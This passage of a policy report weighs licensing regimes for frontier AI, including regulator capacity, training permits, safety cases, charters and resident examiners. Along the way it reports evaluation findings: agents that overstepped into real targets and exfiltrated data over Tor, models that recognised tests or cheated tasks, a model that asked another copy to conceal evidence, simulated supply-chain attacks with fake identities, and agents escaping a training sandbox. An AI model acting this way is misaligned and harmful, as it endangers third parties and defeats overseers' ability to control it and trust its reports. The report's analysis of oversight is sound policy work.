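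Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Mythos 5's rate was about 21% of runs, but a reviewer couldn't use that figure like the rate of a drug's side effect. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible within the rules, though other agents overstepped even with the right instructions. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that their targets were real.

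AISI couldn't have learned any of this from the evaluation's score, which measured progress through the simulated network. It found out because its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a service that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The case supports Carpenter and Ezell's worry about harms that nobody has listed, but it also shows that testing can add to the list, provided someone looks at what the model did as well as whether it succeeded.

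### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. METR saw Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI acknowledges in its report on Astra that such awareness limits what its alignment tests show.

OpenAI did run one test that resembled ordinary work, a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A sample of that size could reveal fairly rare behaviour. If a model misbehaved once in 10,000 tasks, about 30,000 tasks would give testers a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. But the calculation works only if the model behaves in the simulation as it would in real use.

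Other tests of the same two models were less reassuring. OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* by the security company Socket. Socket objects that OpenAI's launch announcement left out what independent evaluators had seen. In simulations, Astra had created fake identities and attempted supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people install. The Next Web reports that in AISI's simulation Astra completed an unrequested attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

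Astra therefore looks better behaved than Sol in one set of tests and worse in another. The results may be compatible, because Astra is a much better hacker and could complete more attacks without attempting more. A reviewer who saw only one set would still get a badly incomplete picture.

METR is somewhat reassured by Sol's open misbehaviour, because it shows that OpenAI can detect such behaviour and is willing to report it. METR says it could become more worried if a later model showed far less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR about attempts to get another copy of a model to conceal evidence. A well-behaved model and one that hides its misbehaviour perfectly would get the same score, however many times reviewers ran the test. Researchers hope to tell them apart by studying a model's internal workings. In 2024, Carpenter and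 Ezell considered it an open question whether those methods would reveal much about large models.

### Tests with clearer answers

Tests of hacking ability are often easier to interpret. If an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a secret string, testers can check whether it has the string and how it got it. Experts can also check a result described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, in which Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and wrote an exploit that ran its own code inside the browser. Irregular says it had disabled one of the browser's protections, so the exploit alone wouldn't have fully compromised an ordinary browser.

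A test can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or more attempts. Such tests therefore give a regulator stronger grounds for refusing a permit than for granting one.

Supporters of an FDA for AI can reply that drug regulators didn't start with good methods either. The 1906 drug law let federal officials remove a drug from the market but not block its sale beforehand. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. According to Carpenter and Ezell, cancer researchers helped develop phased drug trials, and experience at the FDA led to new ways of judging drugs. Reviewers now often accept early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, because counting deaths would take much longer. If regulators had waited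 for settled methods before demanding tests, those methods might have developed far more slowly.

The history of drug regulation is encouraging about what regulators can learn, but less so about how quickly. The system took most of a century to reach its present form, and it advanced partly in response to disasters. Carpenter and Ezell warn that the most severe AI harms might be hard to recover from, which would leave regulators no chance to apply what they had learned.

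Drug reviewers also had an advantage because the human liver stayed the same while they learned to measure damage to it, whereas AI tests can become outdated as models improve. IFP, a Washington think tank, assumes in its cost estimates for the US testing centre that many evaluations will last for years without major updates. METR's difficulty with Sol suggests that some will need major updates sooner.

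### How much reviewing capacity governments have

The US centre for testing AI models, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A temporary loan brought its funding to about $15 million. IFP estimates the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so the $10 million would pay for about 28 people if the centre spent nothing on computing.

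By early 2025 the FDA's drug centre had more than 5,000 employees, though many did not review new drugs. In fiscal 2026 a company applying for approval with clinical data paid a fee of about $4.7 million, so a little over two such applications brought in as much as CAISI's yearly appropriation.

The British institute, AISI, is much better funded than the American one, CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of AISI's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The EU AI Office had more than 125 employees that year, but they included lawyers and policy staff, and frontier models were only part of their work.

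These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the shortfall. The FDA approved about 32 new drugs a year between 1980 and 2022, and it also oversees generics and the thousands of drugs already on sale. Far fewer frontier models come out each year. But a drug application covers a few specific uses, while a reviewer of a general-purpose model may have to consider hacking, biology and much else.

IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a minimal version of its assigned work and $84 million for all of it. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. Representative Obernolte, whose bill would give the centre a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. A larger budget may not be enough to attract the experts the centre needs. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte's committee that they could easily earn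 more in the private sector.

The centre has also had trouble using the staff it has. In his June essay for Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball wrote that the reported stop-work order barred its staff from communicating with other government agencies, and that nobody he knew in the administration had any experience in frontier AI. This is one former official's account, and he relied on other people's reports for the stop-work order. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* supports his account of the centre's leadership. It cites a Washington Post report that Collin Burns lost the director's job after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. His successor resigned after three months. ABC News reports that in November the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

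### People, access or method

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes an office that works with developers through voluntary agreements. Hiring reviewers shortens a backlog, and it would help CAISSI test more models more thoroughly. But it wouldn't give the centre access to things a company prefers to keep private.

Even METR, which had unusually good access to Sol, faced this limit. OpenAI let it read the model's raw reasoning and test a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. But METR says checking whether a model has merely learned to evade a company's monitoring would require deep access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change the evaluation's conclusions, but warns readers not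 to mistake the evaluation for formal oversight.

A legislature could require more access. By law, US bank regulators see hundreds or even thousands of figures on each bank every quarter. Bank examiners make use of this access, and Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of over 60,000 of them across government agencies in 2022.

The lack of reliable methods is harder to fix. More researchers could design tasks that are harder to cheat on, and IFP thinks work on detecting hidden behaviour in models could use many more people. But researchers can't predict when they will solve a problem, whereas an agency can predict how many applications a new reviewer will clear. If ten more people had scored Sol's runs, METR would still have had to decide what to do about the cheating.

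While there are no good methods for testing models, the effect of a permit law depends on who has the burden of proof. Drug companies must show that their products are safe, so Frances Kelsey could hold up thalidomide by finding the data inadequate. If AI developers had the same burden and no test could meet it, they couldn't release any models, however many reviewers the government hired. If the government instead had to show that a model was dangerous, developers could release models whose risks nobody understood, and a shortage of reviewers wouldn't delay them.

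## Proposals to require approval for training, internal use or the company itself

By the end of 2026, people had proposed several ways to oversee AI developers at an earlier stage than market approval would. An agency could approve each large training run. A developer could have to present a safety case before it continues training or lets a new model work on its successor. The government could license the company instead of the model. It could also station examiners inside the company. Some developers have readily accepted this last idea, perhaps because they wouldn't necessarily have to wait for the examiners' approval.

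### Approving large training runs

Under the simplest design, a developer would need a permit for any training run above a set amount of computing power. It would file a plan and couldn't start training until an agency approved it. Sam Altman asked for something similar in 2023, when he called for an agency to license work above a certain scale. If the agency had too few reviewers, training runs would be delayed, which would slow development more directly than a shortage of reviewers would under any of the other designs.

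The training permit would also come before agents could escape from a training environment, as OpenAI's did in May. Refusing it would be more effective than refusing a release, because there would be no weights to steal. Another developer could still train a similar model in a country without the rule.

However, the reviewers would be judging something that nobody has built yet. A drug company that wants to start its first human trial already has the molecule and the results from animals. An AI developer has its previous model, some smaller experiments and a forecast. Reviewers could check the developer's sandboxes and protection against theft much more reliably than they could predict how the new model will behave. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests that Congress could set a security condition of this kind, requiring companies to protect their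 weights from theft by the Chinese government before they train more powerful models.

A developer can calculate in advance whether a training run will cross a computing threshold, but computing is only a rough guide to ability. On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed thresholds based on ability. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI would measure ability by combining perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with other tests.

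If a model gives probability *P* to a text of *N* pieces, its perplexity is *P* to the power −1/*N*. Lower perplexity means better prediction, but it also depends on how the developer cuts up the text. Suppose two models give the same 100-word passage the same probability, (1/16)¹⁰⁰. If one treats each word as a single piece and the other cuts each word in two, their perplexities are 16 and 4, although they predict the passage equally well.

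Regulators could avoid this problem by dividing by the number of characters instead. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the measure also misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, which counting differently wouldn't fix. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures because the company calculates them with internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

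### Safety cases before the next stage

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended it from deploying AI models to developing them, including training and fine-tuning.

In a safety case, the developer makes a claim, breaks it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. A safety case for OpenAI's training runs in May might have claimed that agents couldn't get online because their sandboxes had no internet access. A careful reviewer would have asked what else the sandboxes could reach and learned about the software server that agents later exploited.

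OpenAI published guidelines for such cases on 29 September. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that they cover reinforcement learning but not internal deployment or release. Developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested and set thresholds that block further progress. A live monitor should alert someone on call and automatically pause a run before it does harm. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the plan would be enough but thought carrying it out in full would be a huge improvement.

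By November OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research in sandboxes to practical work by employees, and another before release (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The company says its new requirements slow its releases. If it had too few safety staff, its models should in principle wait for review, as drugs do. But OpenAI wrote these requirements and can relax them when waiting becomes too expensive.

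Dario Amodei wants the law to require something similar. Under his November proposals, companies would have to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing. The government could block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain thresholds and its safeguards had not improved to match.

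Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help improve future ones works differently, because the wait ends automatically. If the agency were short of staff, the model would still start work on its successor on day 91, perhaps without a proper review. The 30-day rule for drug trials has the same weakness. So does the American AI Security Act, a House bill that, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would let a developer deploy a model if the government missed its deadline. However, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Amodei's plan, says a qualified agency could extend the wait. If it could do so just because it hadn't finished its review, a backlog could form after all.

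Safety cases suit a model that keeps changing better than a single training permit does, because the developer has to make a new argument at each stage. They also put the burden of proof on the developer. They don't fix weak tests, because a well-organised argument can still rest on an evaluation that the model recognised as a test.

### A charter for the company

Governments regulate banks without approving each thing a bank does. A national bank needs a charter before it opens, and examiners then check its books, but it doesn't need permission for every loan. Applying this approach, called entity-based regulation, to AI would avoid most of the difficulty of deciding what counts as a new model, because a developer could change its model every day and remain subject to the same conditions.

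Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, released a framework for such charters on 1 October 2026. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), a statement from her office, describes the charter as a condition for entering the industry and staying in it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and smaller ones would need it from a new National AI Charter Authority. Every company would need reapproval after ten years.

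Some conditions concern safety. Executives would certify their company's compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. High-risk systems would also need to pass tests in isolated government facilities and get approval before release, so the framework requires market approval as well as a charter. Other conditions have little to do with reviewing models. For example, a company couldn't own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, and its board would include a union representative.

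A shortage of reviewers would make new companies wait for charters while companies that already had one kept training. It would also delay releases of high-risk systems, but not internal work. Companies worth over $1 billion would be waiting for a vote in Congress, which hiring more reviewers wouldn't speed up. The effects of delay would also depend heavily on whether existing developers could keep operating while they applied.

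The framework isn't yet a bill, and it doesn't define "AI company". A narrow definition might miss a firm that builds models only for its own use, while a broad one could cover a hospital that trains a model on its own scans. The ultimate penalty is the loss of a charter, which Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* calls a corporate death penalty. It is also hard to use, because officials might hesitate to impose it on a company whose models thousands of businesses rely on. The power to shut down a single system would probably matter more from day to day.

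### Examiners inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. He has since reported that the work has begun, and he wants legislation to require other developers to do the same. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) identifies METR researchers as among the first evaluators. The evaluators should be able to see unreleased models and internal safety procedures, which regulators mostly hear about from the companies.

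Such access addresses a serious lack of information. Brundage and colleagues (2026) found that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. But a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also decide what they see. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports and other groups made this objection in a letter to the Senate on 16 September. They asked for mandatory independent audits and closer examination of models before internal as well as external deployment.

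*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy outline, proposes stationing federal examiners at AI companies. Officials would first have six months to publish a scale of AI hazard levels, similar to the Department of Energy's for nuclear facilities, and the safeguards required at each level. The examiners would then have full access to the companies' facilities and models, and would check during development whether each model's safeguards matched its hazard level. Their work would cover only national security, including the risk that people lose control of a model.

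The outline doesn't give these examiners an explicit power to halt training or withhold permission for the next stage, so the company would not have to wait for their approval. If ten examiners had to do the work of twenty, they would check less of what the company did, but the company would carry on at the same speed.

Resident examiners could still improve a permit system's decisions if another body held the veto. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, for example, report to an agency that can order a reactor to shut down. Resident examiners might also shorten any backlog, because they would already know a developer's systems and could review a safety case faster than a Washington office seeing those systems for the first time.

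| Design | What triggers it | Who decides | If reviewers are short | Which weakness of market approval it repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training permit | A planned run above a computing threshold | A government agency | The run waits | Comes before harm in training; delay slows development; a refused model has no weights to leak |
| Safety case | The next stage of training, or use of a new model in AI research | OpenAI under its own process; under Amodei's plan, the government could block | The next stage waits, unless a deadline lets it go ahead | Comes before harm in later training and internal use; delay can slow development; the developer argues again when the model changes |
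| Company charter | Operating as an AI company | Congress or a charter authority | New companies wait; chartered ones keep training | Conditions apply before release and to every version |
| Resident examiners | Developing the most advanced models | The company, unless an agency can act on the findings | Nothing waits | Examiners see internal work and changes, and can judge tests better |

A statute could make any of these compulsory, but only the first three would then require a developer to wait for a decision. None of them would stop a foreign developer from publishing an equally capable model.

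### A laboratory that runs 300 experiments a week

Much AI research consists of small experiments, for which it is harder to say what should need approval. Suppose a laboratory runs 300 experiments a week and its own models design most of them. Each experiment uses 10²² operations, a thousandth of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A permit requirement for large training runs would cover none of these experiments, even though the 15,600 run in a year would together use more than 15 times the EU amount.

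The regulator could require a permit for every experiment instead. If each review took one person a day, this laboratory alone would need 60 full-time reviewers. The American testing centre's $10 million would pay for about 28, who could review 140 of the 300 applications arriving each week. The backlog would grow by 160 a week, mostly because of harmless experiments, such as testing whether a small model learns faster if it sees its training documents in a different order.

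A safety case could cover the whole programme. The laboratory might have to keep the experiments offline, limit the computing power each one uses and get separate approval for any that train a model to hack. Experiments within those limits could go ahead without a new application, as with changes to medical devices that the FDA approves in advance. But 300 harmless experiments can together lead to a much more capable model, so reviewers would also need to review the large training run in which the laboratory combines what it has learned.

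Amodei's waiting period would apply when the laboratory wanted a new model to take over designing the experiments. Meanwhile, the old model could keep designing 300 a week. Under a charter, the experiments would not need approval but would have to meet the charter's conditions.

Resident examiners could check a random sample of experiments. If they checked 15 out of 300 each week, and one of the 300 broke the rules every week, they would have only a 40% chance of finding a violation within ten weeks. They would do better to have software read every record and spend their own time testing the software.

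The most workable rule is probably to require approval when a new model begins to design experiments and again before each large training run. A company makes those decisions a few times a year, so a small office could review them. A shortage of reviewers would delay approval, but the company would keep learning from its experiments while it waited.

### Objections to licensing

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson's complaint that licensing leads to stagnation applies more strongly to a training permit than to market approval, because a training permit delays the research itself. Amodei would reply that some slowing is the purpose, but a delay also postpones whatever good the later models would have done. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm. They propose that the government define dangerous levels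 of automated AI research in advance. If a company crossed one, the government would offer it incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading existing AI more widely. The public should lose less from this than from a general delay.

Other critics find licensing too permissive, because a licence eventually lets the work go ahead. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control.

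Licensing may also favour companies that are already large. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, says that frontier laboratories with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out competitors. Legislators can exempt small firms, as California and New York do for developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue, but Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden. A high computing threshold would exempt most start-ups, but a start-up would reach it just as it became a serious rival to the leaders. The objection is strongest against Jayapal's charter, which even small companies would need, although her framework would also break up some of the largest ones.

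Regulators can get too close to the companies they oversee. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had resident inspectors in 2001. That year, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted an order to shut the plant down for inspection by the end of December, but the commission let it run until February 2002. In March, workers found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The commission's inspector general concluded that the commission had waited in large part to spare the owner money.

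Private testers have similar conflicts of interest. Lorica gives the example of credit rating agencies, which took money from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated and gave top grades to many bad ones. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested products against independent standards to see how they fail. Rotating examiners and publishing their findings would help too. Without any regulator, a company judges its own safety, and it has an even stronger financial interest in going ahead.

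Le Pogam also has the opposite worry, that officials would abuse a power to switch off AI. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI and not at all about aligning the regulator. The Commerce Department's demand on Anthropic in June makes this fear reasonable. But officials made that demand without a licensing law, and a statute with published criteria and a right of appeal might restrain them more than the present arrangement does.

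The government's current testing is hard to scrutinise. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* contrasts this with drugs and cars, for which nobody would accept secret safety tests, though it gives reasons for keeping knowledge of hacking abilities private. Secrecy also makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes publishing the thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the tests classified, so that a developer would know whether it needed a review without seeing the questions. Export rules for encryption have long worked this way, with public limits on key length.

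Lorica's main objection to a ban or pause on self-improvement is that nobody has defined self-improvement clearly enough for a ban or pause to be enforced. He asks whether a coding agent that improves a training pipeline would count, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. A waiting period partly avoids this problem because it bars a particular model from research for a fixed time, whatever the research achieves. But Anthropic's version exempts safety work, so someone has to decide what counts as safety work. A tool that finds out why a model makes mistakes could make the model both safer and more capable. Barring the new model from all AI research would be easier to enforce, but it would delay safety work.

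Finally, strict rules in one country could give others time to catch up. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait set American developers back three months with every new model, and Chinese developers didn't slow down, a six-month lead would disappear after two models and a 12-month lead after four. The setback should be smaller in practice, because researchers could keep using older models during the wait. Amodei would also try to slow China down. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment, cut off remote access to data centres and crack down on distillation.

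An American developer might also avoid a permit that applied only to data centres in the United States by moving its training abroad. A charter would be harder to avoid, because the company would need one to keep its American customers. A developer that moved would also have to find a country with enough electricity and advanced chips, and the United States controls the export of many of those chips.
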